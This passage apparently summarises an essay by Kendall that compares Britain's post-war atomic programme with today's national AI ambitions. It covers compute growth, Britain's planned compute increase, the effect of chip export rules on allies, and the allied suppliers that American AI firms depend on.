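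Kendall writes that the cost of using AI has fallen about tenfold each year, which makes older capabilities cheap for everyone, but that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown four to five times a year for more than a decade. At that rate, Britain's planned twentyfold increase in public computing power between 2025 and 2030 would equal only about two years of growth at the frontier. The plan serves many kinds of research and was never meant to match the American companies. The cost of staying level with them is hard to compare with the £108 million that Britain spent to reach its first bomb, because Hinton's factories kept producing plutonium for years, whereas a national AI model would need replacing soon after it was finished.

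In 1946 Britain mainly lacked the knowledge to build and run its plants, and withholding drawings delayed it by months. The methods for training AI models are much more widely known, but most allies lack the hardware. An ally's sovereign programme could be stopped altogether if it were denied chips, because the most advanced AI chips are mostly American designs that no ally could quickly replace. The chip rule of January 2025 was therefore potentially a greater threat to national AI programmes than either cutoff of 2026, although it never took effect.

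The United States also depends on its allies. American AI companies need memory chips from South Korea and Dutch machines for making the most advanced processors. Washington cannot easily do without these, just as it once needed Britain's uranium. Britain's nearest equivalents today are Arm, whose chip designs Kendall says are in 99 percent of the world's smartphones, and the testers at AISI.
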